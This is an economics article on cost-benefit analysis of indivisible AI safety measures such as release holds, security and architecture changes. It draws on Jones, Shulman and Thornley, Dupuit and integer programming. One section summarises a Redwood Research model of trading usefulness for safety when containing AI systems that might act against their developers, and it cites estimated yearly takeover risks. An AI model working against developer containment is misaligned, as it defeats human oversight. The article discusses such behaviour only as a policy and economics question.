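# Cost-benefit analysis of AI safety measures that come in discrete steps

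## What a discrete safety measure is and what marginal reasoning assumes

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of deciding whether an action is worth taking by comparing its expected benefits and costs in the same unit, usually money. Governments have long used it for road safety and pollution rules. Economists have more recently applied it to AI safety, where the benefit is a lower chance that an AI system causes serious harm and the cost is the money, time or capability given up to get it. Many AI safety measures don't come in quantities, but the usual textbook analysis treats safety as a quantity and the problem as how much of it to buy.

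A discrete safety measure is one that a developer adopts whole or not at all, or at best in a few large steps. Examples include holding back the release of a finished model, switching to a new method for training the next model, and changing a model's architecture (the design of the network itself), for instance so that outsiders can more easily inspect its reasoning.

The lumpiness can come from three places, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different sums.

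- The measure may be on or off by nature. A network has a given component or lacks it, and on any particular day the public can use a model or cannot. Economists call this indivisibility.
- The benefit may have a threshold. A developer can spend on security a little at a time, but guarding nine of the ten servers that hold copies of a model does little against a thief who can reach the tenth. The benefit is close to nothing until the last server is safe, and then it arrives at once.
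- The measure may carry a large fixed cost. Before a new training method makes any model safer, engineers have to rebuild their tools and repeat expensive training runs. Applying the method to one more model afterwards may cost little.

One measure can have several of these features. An architectural change, for example, is either made or not and has a fixed cost, and it may be unclear whether its benefit has a threshold.

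### The marginal rule

Let x be the amount of safety, B(x) its total benefit and C(x) its total cost. The developer wants the x that makes net benefit, B(x) − C(x), as large as possible. Marginal reasoning finds it by looking at one small further unit. If that unit brings more benefit than cost, buy it, and keep going until the two are equal:

B′(x) = C′(x)

Here B′ and C′ are the slopes of the two curves, that is, the benefit and cost of the next small unit. Marginal reasoning is attractive because we can tell whether to do more or less from the slopes near the present position, without knowing the whole of either curve.

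That shortcut works only under certain conditions, and each one fails in its own way.

- x has to be divisible. If the curves balance at six tenths of an architectural change, no such thing is for sale, and rounding up to a whole one may be worse than doing nothing.
- The curves have to be smooth. At a jump there is no slope to compare, and the best point is often right at the jump, where the rule cannot find it.
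- Marginal benefit has to fall as x rises. Suppose the benefit is x² up to a limit of x = 10, and each unit costs 4. The slopes are equal at x = 2, where the developer has spent 8 for a benefit of 4. That is the worst point on the whole range. The best is x = 10, with a benefit of 100 for a cost of 40, and a developer who began at zero and took only small steps that paid for themselves would never leave zero.
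- Marginal cost must not fall. Suppose a training method costs $10 million to set up and $100,000 for each use, and each use is worth $1 million. The first use looks like a terrible bargain. Thirty uses cost $13 million and bring $30 million.

Economists call the last two failures non-convexity. The curves bend so that a point no small change can improve may still not be the best one.

The way to correct marginal reasoning depends on what makes the measure discrete. If the measure has a fixed cost, the marginal rule still gives the right amount once the developer has decided to start. To decide whether to start, the developer needs the total test, which compares the measure's whole benefit with its whole cost, relative to not adopting it. If the measure has a threshold, the developer uses the total test to choose between zero and a point at or beyond the threshold. For an on-or-off measure,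 only the total test applies.

Choosing among several whole options requires an incremental test as well as the total test. The incremental test compares the extra benefit of each option with its extra cost over the next cheaper one. Suppose a two-month hold on a release costs 10 and brings a benefit of 30, while a six-month hold costs 40 and brings 45. Both are better than releasing at once, but the longer hold fails the incremental test because it costs 30 more than the shorter one and adds only 15 in benefit. As the options get closer together, the incremental test turns into the marginal rule. Choosing among several indivisible measures under one budget is harder still.

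### Putting a price on a smaller risk

All three rules use an estimate of the benefit. For a safety measure, the standard estimate is the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A measure that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 percent to 2 percent has an expected benefit of $10 million.

When the loss is human life, analysts use the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) defines it as the extra cost people would bear for reductions in risk that together lower the expected number of deaths by one. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own annual risk of death by one in 10,000, the value is the $10 million they would pay in total to prevent one expected death. The department draws its estimates mainly from the extra wages that employers pay for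 riskier jobs. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives a value of $14.2 million for a base year of 2025.

At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. Almost every economic argument for spending on AI risk uses this calculation, but a 1 percent risk is larger than those the method is normally used for. The Department of Transportation warns against applying a constant value to risks substantially larger than the ones it deals with, because people cannot keep paying in proportion to the risk once the payment takes up much of their income. The $100,000 is already more than the average US income of around $85,000 a year. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) also reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting money values on the health benefits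 of cleaner air in January 2026, on the ground that the figures implied more certainty than was justified.

### Jones's model, the standard smooth case

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, supplies the clearest example of marginal reasoning about AI safety. He takes the development of AI as given (an earlier paper of his dealt with when to stop it) and considers a representative person with income y, who divides it between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk of extinction. The person maximizes

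u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, with c + x = y

where u is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) the probability of extinction, V the value of the rest of life and β a discount for the fact that it lies in the future. The best x satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

This is B′ = C′ in different notation. The left side is the cost, in lost consumption, of spending one more dollar, and the right side is the value of the resulting drop in risk.

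Jones then picks a shape for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending can remove a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones's baseline has a one-time risk of 1 percent over ten years, half of it removable, and he assumes that spending one full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Because the risk curve is exponential, each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, and because of the utility function, each further dollar spent lowers utility by more. All four conditions for the marginal rule therefore hold by assumption.

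In Jones's baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which leaves an extinction risk of 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk lowers the best level to 8.3 percent of GDP, while counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across these runs, and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of them and zero in 33.1 percent. For scale, Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

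When these yearly figures are totaled, the cost seems to exceed the benefit. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to nearly 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. This lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model counts income over a ten-year period but sets the value of life at 180 times a single year's consumption. Dividing that value by ten makes the units consistent. Because the equation multiplies the value of life by the risk, this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones notes that the best spending is zero at a risk of 0.1 percent. With consistent units, the best spending would therefore be zero at his baseline risk of 1 percent and 15.8 percent of GDP at a risk of 10 percent.

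That weakens the claim that a 1 percent risk is enough to justify enormous spending. It weakens the broader conclusion less, which the economist Judith Chevalier calls seemingly "incontrovertible" in *Existential AI risk* (2025), her published discussion of the paper. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With those estimates, the corrected equation still gives about 8 to 16 percent of GDP. The conclusion then depends on the survey answers and on the assumed effectiveness of spending, for which Jones offers a range but no data. Chevalier also points out that he does not specify who would do the spending.

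The smooth risk curve matters just as much for discrete measures. In Jones's model, it is best to spend nothing if the first dollar brings less benefit than it costs, because returns only fall from there. Suppose the risk is still 1 percent and half of it can be removed, but only once spending reaches a tenth of a year's GDP. The first dollar then achieves nothing, so by this test the best amount to spend is zero, even though the whole measure costs $8,500 a person and is worth $50,000.

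A well-known result in security economics has the same weakness. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this ceiling to controls on AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, and concludes that a programme spending over a third of the expected harm is over-insuring. The ceiling depends on returns to spending that fall steeply. A single indivisible control that costs 60 percent of the expected loss and removes all of it exceeds the ceiling, but its total benefit is still well above its total cost.

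Marginal reasoning suits some AI safety decisions well. Computing power can be divided finely, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that splits it among capability research, safety research and paying customers. The developer must decide whether the next unit for safety research should come from capability research or from customers. In Gan's baseline, it should come from customers if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of the computing power once capability research is finished. Below that share, capability research should contribute too. The best source changes at this threshold, but the amount moved to safety research can still vary smoothly, so comparing small units is legitimate.

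### The total test on a package of measures

Other economists compare whole futures instead of marginal changes. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world with risky transformative AI to one in which the good outcome is certain but society gives up a share of its consumption every year, forever. Even with the risk near the bottom of expert estimates, their social planner would give up at least 10 percent. This share is the most that certainty would be worth, and it doesn't show whether anyone can buy certainty at that price or any other.

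In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate the cost and effect of a specific package of US government programmes against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower, by at least 0.1 percentage points, the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. Given a world population under 9 billion, that would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years.

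So the package passes, even though most of the assumptions are unfavorable to it. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect, which raises the ratio of benefit to cost above 5. Also using the department's central value of life and a 3 percent discount rate raises it above 20. The effect on risk is the weakest part of the argument. They support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment, in which they imagine a great many worlds that fit the present evidence and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They find that plausible. This is still a judgment, but the package would break even at about 0.06 points, so it would pass even if the true effect were somewhat smaller than 0.1.

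Even if the whole package passes a cost-benefit test, some of its parts may not be worth their cost. Work on AI accounts for perhaps $10 billion of the total, and on the same cautious figures it would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe by roughly 1 in 65,000, a much smaller reduction than the whole package needs. But overlap makes a measure harder to justify once another is in place. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 1 percent risk from engineered pathogens, where safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak and a monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk. Whichever comes second would remove only a quarter of a point, and the incremental test should use this smaller number.

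The answer also depends on whose benefits count. On these figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Commenters on Jones's paper raised a more awkward objection in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* ("ooms" means orders of magnitude). Charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than the $10 million value of a statistical life. The comparison isn't quite fair, because $10 million is the value Americans place on a benefit and $5,000 is the cost of producing one. Counting deaths prevented worldwide, Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $80,000 per life saved if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points and $16,000 if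 it cuts it by 0.5.

Even so, the charities save more present lives for the same money. To match them on present lives alone, the package would have to cut the risk by 1.6 percentage points, and Shulman and Thornley put the entire risk for the decade at about 1.85%. One reply in the thread was that Jones is addressing governments, which count their own citizens and already use the $10 million figure. That is a fair defence of the total test when a government applies it with "do nothing" as the alternative. But a donor who can send the money anywhere could fund the charities instead. For that donor, the case for the package has to rest on the value of future generations, on the limits to how fast global health programmes can grow, or on choosing the parts of the package that cost least for the risk they remove.

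## Choosing among measures that cannot be divided

Economists studied indivisible choices long before anyone applied that work to AI. Their standard example is a bridge, which has to be built whole. Building it costs a great deal, but once it is open, each additional crossing costs almost nothing. In *On the measurement of the utility of public works* (1844), the French engineer Jules Dupuit set out how to decide whether to build one.

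### Dupuit's footbridge

Some capable engineers valued France's roads at 500 million francs a year, the amount French society paid to move goods and people along them. Dupuit objected that, by this method, better carts that halved the cost of transport would make the roads half as useful. The 500 million francs is only a lower bound on the roads' worth. Dupuit instead measured the worth of a thing to someone by the most that person would give up to have it.

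His example is a free footbridge with 2,080,000 crossings a year. He imagined a toll that rises one centime at a time. The first centime stops 330,000 crossings, so those were worth about a centime each, or 3,300 francs together. The second stops another 294,000, worth 5,880 francs. At 15 centimes nobody crosses, and the value of all the crossings adds up to 102,000 francs a year. The bridge is worth having if upkeep and interest on the building cost come to less than that.

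This is the total test, and income from the bridge can't replace it. On Dupuit's figures, a single toll can raise at most 38,720 francs, at 4 centimes. A bridge that cost 50,000 francs a year would lose money at every toll and still be worth twice its cost. Income is an even worse guide to the value of an AI safety measure, because many of the people the measure protects never buy anything from the developer.

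In *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (1938), Harold Hotelling drew on Dupuit to argue that everything should sell at marginal cost, and that toll bridges are therefore wasteful. A 5-centime toll on Dupuit's bridge deters crossings worth 36,000 francs that would have cost almost nothing. But a price near zero doesn't show whether the bridge is worth building, so defenders of marginal-cost pricing added what Wiseman, in *The theory of public utility price* (1957), calls the investment principle: a project should be built only if a monopolist could recover its cost by charging each user the most that user would pay. On Dupuit's bridge this monopolist would collect 102,000 francs, so the principle is equivalent to the total test.

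Wiseman objected that economists were applying marginal criteria to a problem "whose essence is discrete change", and that nobody had explained which decisions count as investments. Building a railway bridge commits resources for longer than hiring a porter does, but the difference is one of degree. The marginal cost of a journey is close to zero when measured over an afternoon, but it includes the cost of the track when measured over the track's whole life.

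The same ambiguity affects the fixed cost of a new AI training method, which matters only until the developer has paid it. A workable answer to Wiseman is to count every cost the developer could still avoid by choosing differently today. This gives a definite figure for each decision, though the figure falls as the developer spends money it can't get back.

Dupuit also compared a project with what would have happened without it. In another of his examples, a town buys 10,000 tons of stone a year from a nearby quarry at 20 francs a ton. A new canal then brings stone from 100 leagues away for 15 francs a ton, and the town buys 30,000 tons. Without the canal, the town would have kept buying from the nearby quarry, so Dupuit measures the gain against that and puts it at 96,000 francs. The engineer Navier would have valued the canal by what it saves over carting the same stone the same distance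 by road, which nobody would have done, and put the gain at 87 francs a ton, or 2.61 million francs. Anyone valuing a hold on an AI release can make Navier's mistake by comparing it with a release that has no safeguards, when the developer would otherwise have released the model with filters and monitoring.

### Two versions of one measure

In another of Dupuit's examples, a company builds a second bridge beside an existing one, and the competition halves the toll. Twice as many people now cross the old bridge, and nobody uses the new one. The public gains, but Dupuit does not credit the gain to the new bridge, because the owner of the old one could have cut the toll without it.

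Versions of a single safety measure need the same treatment. A 3-month hold on a release might cost 4 and gain 10, while a 12-month hold costs 12 and gains 15. Both pass the total test, but the longer hold fails the incremental test because its extra nine months cost 8 and add only 5. A developer that skips the incremental test could end up with a net benefit of 3 instead of 6. Courts must make a similar comparison when a claimant names a precaution that the defendant left out.

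With more than two versions, the incremental test can miss the best one. Suppose the developer could also choose a 6-month hold that costs 9 and gains 12, and that the full year now gains 19 because it is long enough to finish rebuilding the company's security. A developer who considers one step at a time would stop at three months, because going to six costs 5 more and gains only 2 more. But the 12-month hold has a net benefit of 7, the highest of the three. It's safer to calculate the net benefit of every version and choose the highest.

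Gain per unit of cost is no substitute for that. A one-week hold that costs 1 and gains 4 has by far the best ratio, and its net benefit is only 3. (If the developer can hold the model back from some users and not others, it has more versions to compare and smaller gaps between them.)

### A budget and three measures

Ratios look more useful when a developer can't afford everything that passes the total test. Suppose it has a safety budget of 10 and three candidates:

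| Measure | Cost | Gain | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training method | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Hold on a release | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Architecture change | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |

Starting with the measure that has the best ratio and working down until the money runs out does not always produce the largest gain. The developer would buy the training method, gain 12, and have 4 left, which is too little for either of the other two measures. Buying those two instead would use the whole budget and gain 18.

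Ranking by ratio is an established method in public economics. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) shows that selecting public projects is equivalent to two problems that look quite different, one of which is dividing bundles of goods. The ranking goes wrong here because it leaves 4 unspent. If the measures were divisible, the developer would buy the training method and four fifths of a hold, for a gain of 19.2, and no set of whole measures can do better than that. So the loss from ranking can't exceed the gain from the first measure that doesn't fit. The loss hardly matters if that measure is one of hundreds, but when two measures use up the budget, it can be a third of the achievable gain, as it is here.

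If the list is short, the developer can evaluate every set of measures. Three measures give eight sets, counting the empty one, and ten give 1,024, which a computer can check quickly.

### Why no price picks out the best set

A large organisation that prefers not to compare sets of measures centrally could announce a price for its safety budget and let each team go ahead if its measure gains at least that much per unit of cost. This works very well when measures can be divided, which is a large part of why economists like prices. It can't work in the example, because the price would have to be at most 1.8 for the hold and the architecture change to go ahead, but above 2 to keep the training method out.

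With indivisibilities, nobody can recognise the best plan by checking whether its activities are profitable at competitive prices, as Bjørndal and Jörnsten summarise Scarf's point in *Allocation of resources in the presence of indivisibilities* (2004). Herbert Scarf, in *The Allocation of Resources in the Presence of Indivisibilities* (1994), treated this as the main difficulty that indivisibility creates for economic theory. He replaced the profit check with what he called a quantity test, which compares a plan directly with alternatives.

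Others had tried to preserve a role for prices. Ralph Gomory recalled a meeting, when he was a consultant to the US Navy, about a linear programming model of a task force. Linear programming finds the best mix of activities within fixed limits, assuming every activity can be divided. A presenter remarked that whole numbers would be nice, since 1.3 aircraft carriers were not directly usable. Gomory later invented a method that produces whole-number answers. It starts from the fractional solution and adds constraints that rule it out without ruling out any whole-number plan.

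In the budget example, two such constraints are enough. The training method can't be combined with the hold, because together they cost 11, or with the architecture change, for the same reason. Suppose each constraint has a price of 9. The training method is subject to both, so it is charged 18 for a gain of 12 and is rejected. The hold and the architecture change are each charged 9 and break even. These prices do support the best set, but they apply to two particular pairs of measures. Nobody could have announced them before working out which measures can't be combined, and by then most of the problem is solved. The budget has a price of zero, although the developer spends all of it.

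Gomory and Baumol (1960), in *Integer programming and pricing*, studied how prices of this kind relate to the extra yield from one more unit of a scarce resource, a relation that is not straightforward. Klevorick and Alcaly (1966), in *A Note on the Dual Prices of Integer Programs*, examined cases where the method puts a price on a free good, and conceded that even their own fix might not be entirely satisfactory. Williams (1997), in *Integer programming and pricing revisited*, describes a later, more general set of prices that corrects some of the deficiencies.

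The underlying trouble is that the budget doesn't have one marginal value:

| Budget | Best set | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Training method | 12 |
| 10 | Hold and architecture change | 18 |
| 11 to 15 | Training method and either of the others | 21 |
| 16 | All three | 30 |

Raising the budget from 9 to 10 is worth 6, and raising it to 11 is worth another 3. The next four units are worth nothing, but the one after that, from 15 to 16, is worth 9. The best set of measures also changes with the budget. A developer whose budget rises from 9 to 10 should adopt the other two measures instead of the one it had planned.

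### Measures that work only together

In the cases so far, the gains from separate measures add up. Shulman and Thornley's pathogen example showed that overlap can make two measures worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Complementary measures are worth more together than that sum, and evaluating them leads to a different kind of error.

Suppose a developer worried about a dangerous model could withhold it from release, secure the servers that store it, or do both. Either measure alone achieves little, because people could still steal the model from unsecured servers or download it once it is released. Suppose also that each measure costs 5 and has a benefit of 2 alone, and that the two together have a benefit of 14. The net benefit is then −3 for either measure alone and 4 for both. A committee that considers one measure at a time will reject both, and each rejection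 will be correct as long as the other measure is also rejected.

The hold also has no single value, because its benefit depends on whether the locks are in place. It gains 2 alone but adds 12 if the locks are already there. The locks likewise add 12 if the hold is already in place. Adding these two figures gives 24, but the pair gains only 14. A figure for the benefit of one measure therefore means very little until we know what else the developer is doing.

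Often the developer has to start with one measure before it can be sure of the other. Suppose it commits to the hold, and the security work might fall through before it costs anything. If p is the chance that the security work goes ahead, the expected net benefit of starting is

4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3

which is positive when p is above about 43 percent. Below that, the pair is still a good idea and starting on it is not.

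Complementary measures are also much harder to estimate. Ten measures whose gains add up need only ten estimates, which a computer can use to find the best combination. If any of the measures might interact, each of the 1,023 possible combinations needs its own estimate, and no developer will produce that many. In practice, the developer has to use its understanding of how the measures work to put together a few packages, such as the hold with the locks that make it effective, and apply the total test to each.

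### A smooth curve with two peaks

Small steps can also fail when a measure is perfectly divisible, if the curve is non-convex. Suppose the developer can spend any amount x on security and the net benefit is

N(x) = −3x⁴ + 40x³ − 162x² + 216x

The formula is invented and has no meaning beyond making the numbers come out whole:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
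| N(x) | 0 | 91 | 56 | 27 | 64 | 155 | 216 | 91 |

Basic security precautions might stop careless intruders and quickly save more than they cost. Stricter rules might then slow the staff down without stopping a skilled thief, until the rules become strict enough to stop the thief too.

The slope of the curve is −12(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 6), so marginal benefit equals marginal cost at x = 1, x = 3 and x = 6. The point at x = 3 is the bottom of a dip. A developer that starts at zero and takes small steps will stop at x = 1, where the net benefit is less than half of what it would be at x = 6. Trying a bit more security won't correct the mistake. Adding one, two or three units lowers the net benefit, so a developer that tried any of these would be reassured that it had been right to stop. To find an improvement, it has to consider a jump of more than three and a third units.

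*Production Sets with Indivisibilities* (Scarf, 1981) provides a theory of how far to look for a better plan when activities come in whole numbers. It describes the smallest system of neighbourhoods for which a plan that is better than all its neighbours is the best plan overall. For problems with two activities, it shows that a search through these neighbourhoods can finish quickly. Using the theory requires knowing the technology, however, so a developer that doesn't know the shape of its own curve can't work out how large a change to consider. In practice, it can instead estimate the cost of at least one plan on a completely different scale from its present one.

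### When marginal reasoning returns

Indivisibility matters less as the number of separate decisions grows. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn used a stamping mill and shovels as examples. A firm can't buy half of either, but if it has hundreds of shovels, it can change its stock by a fraction of a percent. A firm that needs one stamping mill can only buy a whole one or go without.

To see the effect in the budget example, suppose a company faces the same three choices in each of 100 products and has one budget of 1,000. It can buy the training method for all 100 products, which costs 600, and spend the remaining 400 on 80 of the 200 holds and architecture changes, for a total gain of 1,920. If each product had its own budget of 10, the best set for each would give a total gain of 1,800. Setting a price also works again. If each unit of cost must bring a gain of at least 1.8, every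 training method goes ahead and the other measures break even, so the company can pick any 80 of them.

The general result is the Shapley–Folkman theorem. Suppose we have many decisions, each with its own list of whole options, and we track a few totals, such as total cost and total gain. Suppose also that we could mix options, for instance by taking four fifths of a hold. The theorem states that if we can reach certain totals by mixing options in every decision, we can also reach them by mixing in no more decisions than the number of totals we track and taking whole options in the rest. Here we track two totals, so we need to mix options for at most two products, whether there are 100 or 10,000. The error from rounding those two to whole options soon becomes trivial next to the total as the number of products grows.

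The condition is that the decisions are separate, so that their costs and gains add up, and that each is a small part of the total. Many routine safety choices probably meet it, such as which of several hundred tests to run, or how closely to monitor each of many small products. The largest choices don't, because a frontier developer releases only a few flagship models a year, and choosing one architecture for 100 products is a single decision. Gains also don't add up if any one unsafe release could cause the entire loss, because holding back 99 of 100 unsafe releases may then achieve very little.

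### The safety-usefulness tradeoff model

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) applies a version of the ranking rule from the budget example to AI safety. It comes from Redwood Research, which works on containing AI systems that might be acting against their developers. In the model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and this limit is its safety budget. Within that budget, it adopts the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can either invent techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more, which at the extreme might mean not training or deploying a model at all.

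The author thinks the model fits two situations. In the first, a reasonable developer shares your beliefs and values but is rushed, and cuts corners only because, for example, a worse competitor is a year behind. In the second, employees who can threaten to quit negotiate with their company, which might accept changes up to some total cost and let the employees choose them. In both situations, the people choosing the measures care how well the measures work.

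Choices stop being efficient when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs. A company that wants to quiet internal critics will adopt whatever does so at the lowest cost. If it answers to outside risk assessors, it will work on measures the assessors can justify to their own audience. Legislators have to name measures in advance and prefer ones that an outsider can verify. A legal cap on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would make choices efficient again, but the author finds that implausible. He expects companies to run risks of roughly 10 or 20 percent a year, and a government that believed such figures would do something far more drastic than set a cap. In these cases, which he considers plausibly the more important ones, he would rank measures by political feasibility. That depends partly on the cost to the developer, but also on how easy a measure is to explain and check,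 and on who likes it.

Indivisible measures complicate the model even for the reasonable developer, the case where it is supposed to work best. Such a developer would choose the best set of measures, not those with the best ratios, so "most safety per unit of cost" is at most a shorthand. Safety also does not improve steadily as the budget rises or costs fall. On the figures above, campaigners who got the budget raised from 11 to 15 would achieve nothing. At a budget of 10, researchers who cut the cost of the training method from 6 to 5.5 would also achieve nothing, whereas a cut to 5 would let the developer combine it with another measure and raise the gain from 18 to 21. When the measures are large, it seems better to ask for a specific one and find out what it would take to get it than to push for a slightly bigger budget. The author recommends something similar for the political cases,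 though for other reasons.

The idea of a budget also depends on what usefulness means. One Redwood Research definition counts safety as the chance that your own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness as the chance that other people cause none. Both then measure the same kind of risk. A developer that weighs them correctly should adopt any package that lowers its own risk by more than it raises everyone else's, which is the total test. Pushing that developer to sacrifice more usefulness for safety would make the world more dangerous. Raising the safety budget makes sense only if the developer is making a mistake or cares about something you don't.

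### Whether it is enough to know that more is better

One tempting argument for skipping most of this arithmetic is that, although nobody knows the ideal level of AI safety, it's enough to know that the present level is too low. Similarly, a collector who can buy a painting for $5 million doesn't need to know whether it is worth $8 million or $80 million.

The painting is a poor argument for this conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. Because a painting is indivisible, the collector compares its whole value with its whole price, which is the total test. She needs so little information because a lower bound on the value is enough. Dupuit made the same point about public works. If we can show that a bridge is worth more than 80,000 francs a year and it costs less than that, we should build it, even if we can't say whether it is worth 120,000. If a canal is certainly worth less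 than six million francs and would cost more than that, we should not build it.

So a developer can make a yes-or-no decision without knowing the optimum. But to choose among several options, it needs a bound on the difference between them. If the developer is sure that the 12-month hold gains at least 13, it knows that the hold passes the total test, since the hold costs 12. To prefer it to the 3-month hold, the developer would have to know that the extra nine months add at least 8.

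"A little more would be better" describes the slope at the present position, and it points toward the best choice only if the curve has a single peak. On the two-peaked curve, a developer at x = 2 would correctly find that a little less security is better, and would move away from the best point. With discrete measures, there may be no option that provides a little more. The developer that has spent 6 of its 10 on a training method can agree that it should do more, but no other measure fits within the remaining 4. Its best move is to replace the training method with the other two measures. Similarly, a proposal might delay a very powerful system by ten years to reduce the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 1 percent. Someone can be certain that governments undervalue AI safety and still not know whether to accept the proposal, because that depends on the total losses from the ten-year delay.

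The argument does work for cheap steps that leave the other options open, such as requiring leading developers to publish their safety protocols or protecting employees who report violations. A rough lower bound on the benefit is enough to justify those steps. But even these two may be complementary, since a published protocol is worth more if employees can safely report that the company is ignoring it.

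## Unknown thresholds and the effect of one developer among several

In the threshold examples so far, the developer knew how much was enough, but usually it doesn't. For instance, nobody knows exactly how much security would keep a determined thief from copying a model. This uncertainty can help, because the expected benefit may then rise gradually with each added measure instead of jumping at a known point, which would make marginal reasoning work again.

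### How uncertainty smooths a step

Suppose a benefit V arrives in full once effort reaches a threshold, and not before. The developer doesn't know where the threshold lies, but it can estimate F(x), the probability that x units of effort are enough. The expected benefit of x units is V·F(x), and the expected benefit of the next small unit is

V·f(x)

Here f is the density, or the slope of F. It is high where the threshold is likely to be and zero where it can't be.

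Let V be 100 and let each unit cost 6. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, each unit has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that reaches it. Each unit therefore has an expected benefit of 10, which exceeds its cost of 6, so the developer should buy all ten, for a net benefit of 40. Marginal reasoning gives the right answer from the first unit, even though the actual benefit arrives all at once.

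Now suppose the developer learns that the threshold lies between 7 and 9, with every point in that range equally likely. The first seven units cost 6 each and bring no benefit on their own, so a developer that judges units one at a time will never start. The next two units each add an expected benefit of 50. All nine units cost 54 and bring a benefit of 100, for a net benefit of 46. The better information has made the project more valuable, but the marginal rule no longer works, so the developer must again compare total benefit with total cost.

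Many real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 10, with a probability density that rises linearly to a peak at 5 and then falls linearly. Marginal benefit then equals marginal cost at 1.5 units, where the net loss is largest (4.5), and again at 8.5 units, where the net gain is largest (44.5). A developer at zero that looks only one unit ahead sees an expected benefit of 2 for a cost of 6, so it stays at zero.

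The marginal rule is safe if the density never rises, meaning the next unit is at least as likely to reach the threshold as any later one. Jones's model of spending on extinction risk meets this condition. His risk curve has the same form as V·F(x) with an exponential distribution, so we can read it as a belief about where a single step lies instead of a claim that safety improves smoothly. On that reading, there is an even chance that one year's GDP would be enough, and the threshold is most likely to be at the first dollar, which seems a strange belief about a hard technical problem.

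Too much uncertainty can also sink a project. If the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 20, each unit brings an expected 5 for a cost of 6, and the developer should buy none. If it then found out that the threshold was at 8, it should buy eight units and gain 52. (Whether to wait for such information is a separate question.)

### Whether one small contribution makes a difference

Philosophers have long disputed the same calculation, mostly using chickens as the example. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers a shopper at a butcher's counter. The butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 leads to an order for another 25 birds. A shopper who can't tell which purchase this will be has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, for an expected effect of one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a 1 in T chance of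 affecting T chickens always has an expected effect of one chicken.

Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act matter, against the charge that it excuses everyone who takes part in a harmful practice. He calls cases like the butcher's "triggering cases". In our terms, he assumes a flat density, as in the example where every unit was worth 10.

In his account, individual effects need not add up to the effect of the group. A shopper's place in the queue doesn't matter. If 67 people buy chickens today, the butcher orders two crates whichever one of them stays at home, so nobody makes a difference, yet the butcher still orders 50 chickens. If exactly 50 people buy, each of them makes a difference of 25 chickens. These differences add up to 1,250, although the butcher again orders only 50.

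Kagan allows one exception. If reliable informants told him that exactly 66 other people would buy today, he would know that his own purchase had no effect, and a consequentialist could not object to it. He thinks such information is rare.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that we often know enough to judge that one purchase is very unlikely to trigger a threshold. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, or one shirt in expectation. Budolfson puts the expected effect at essentially zero, because sales will almost certainly not land on the threshold.

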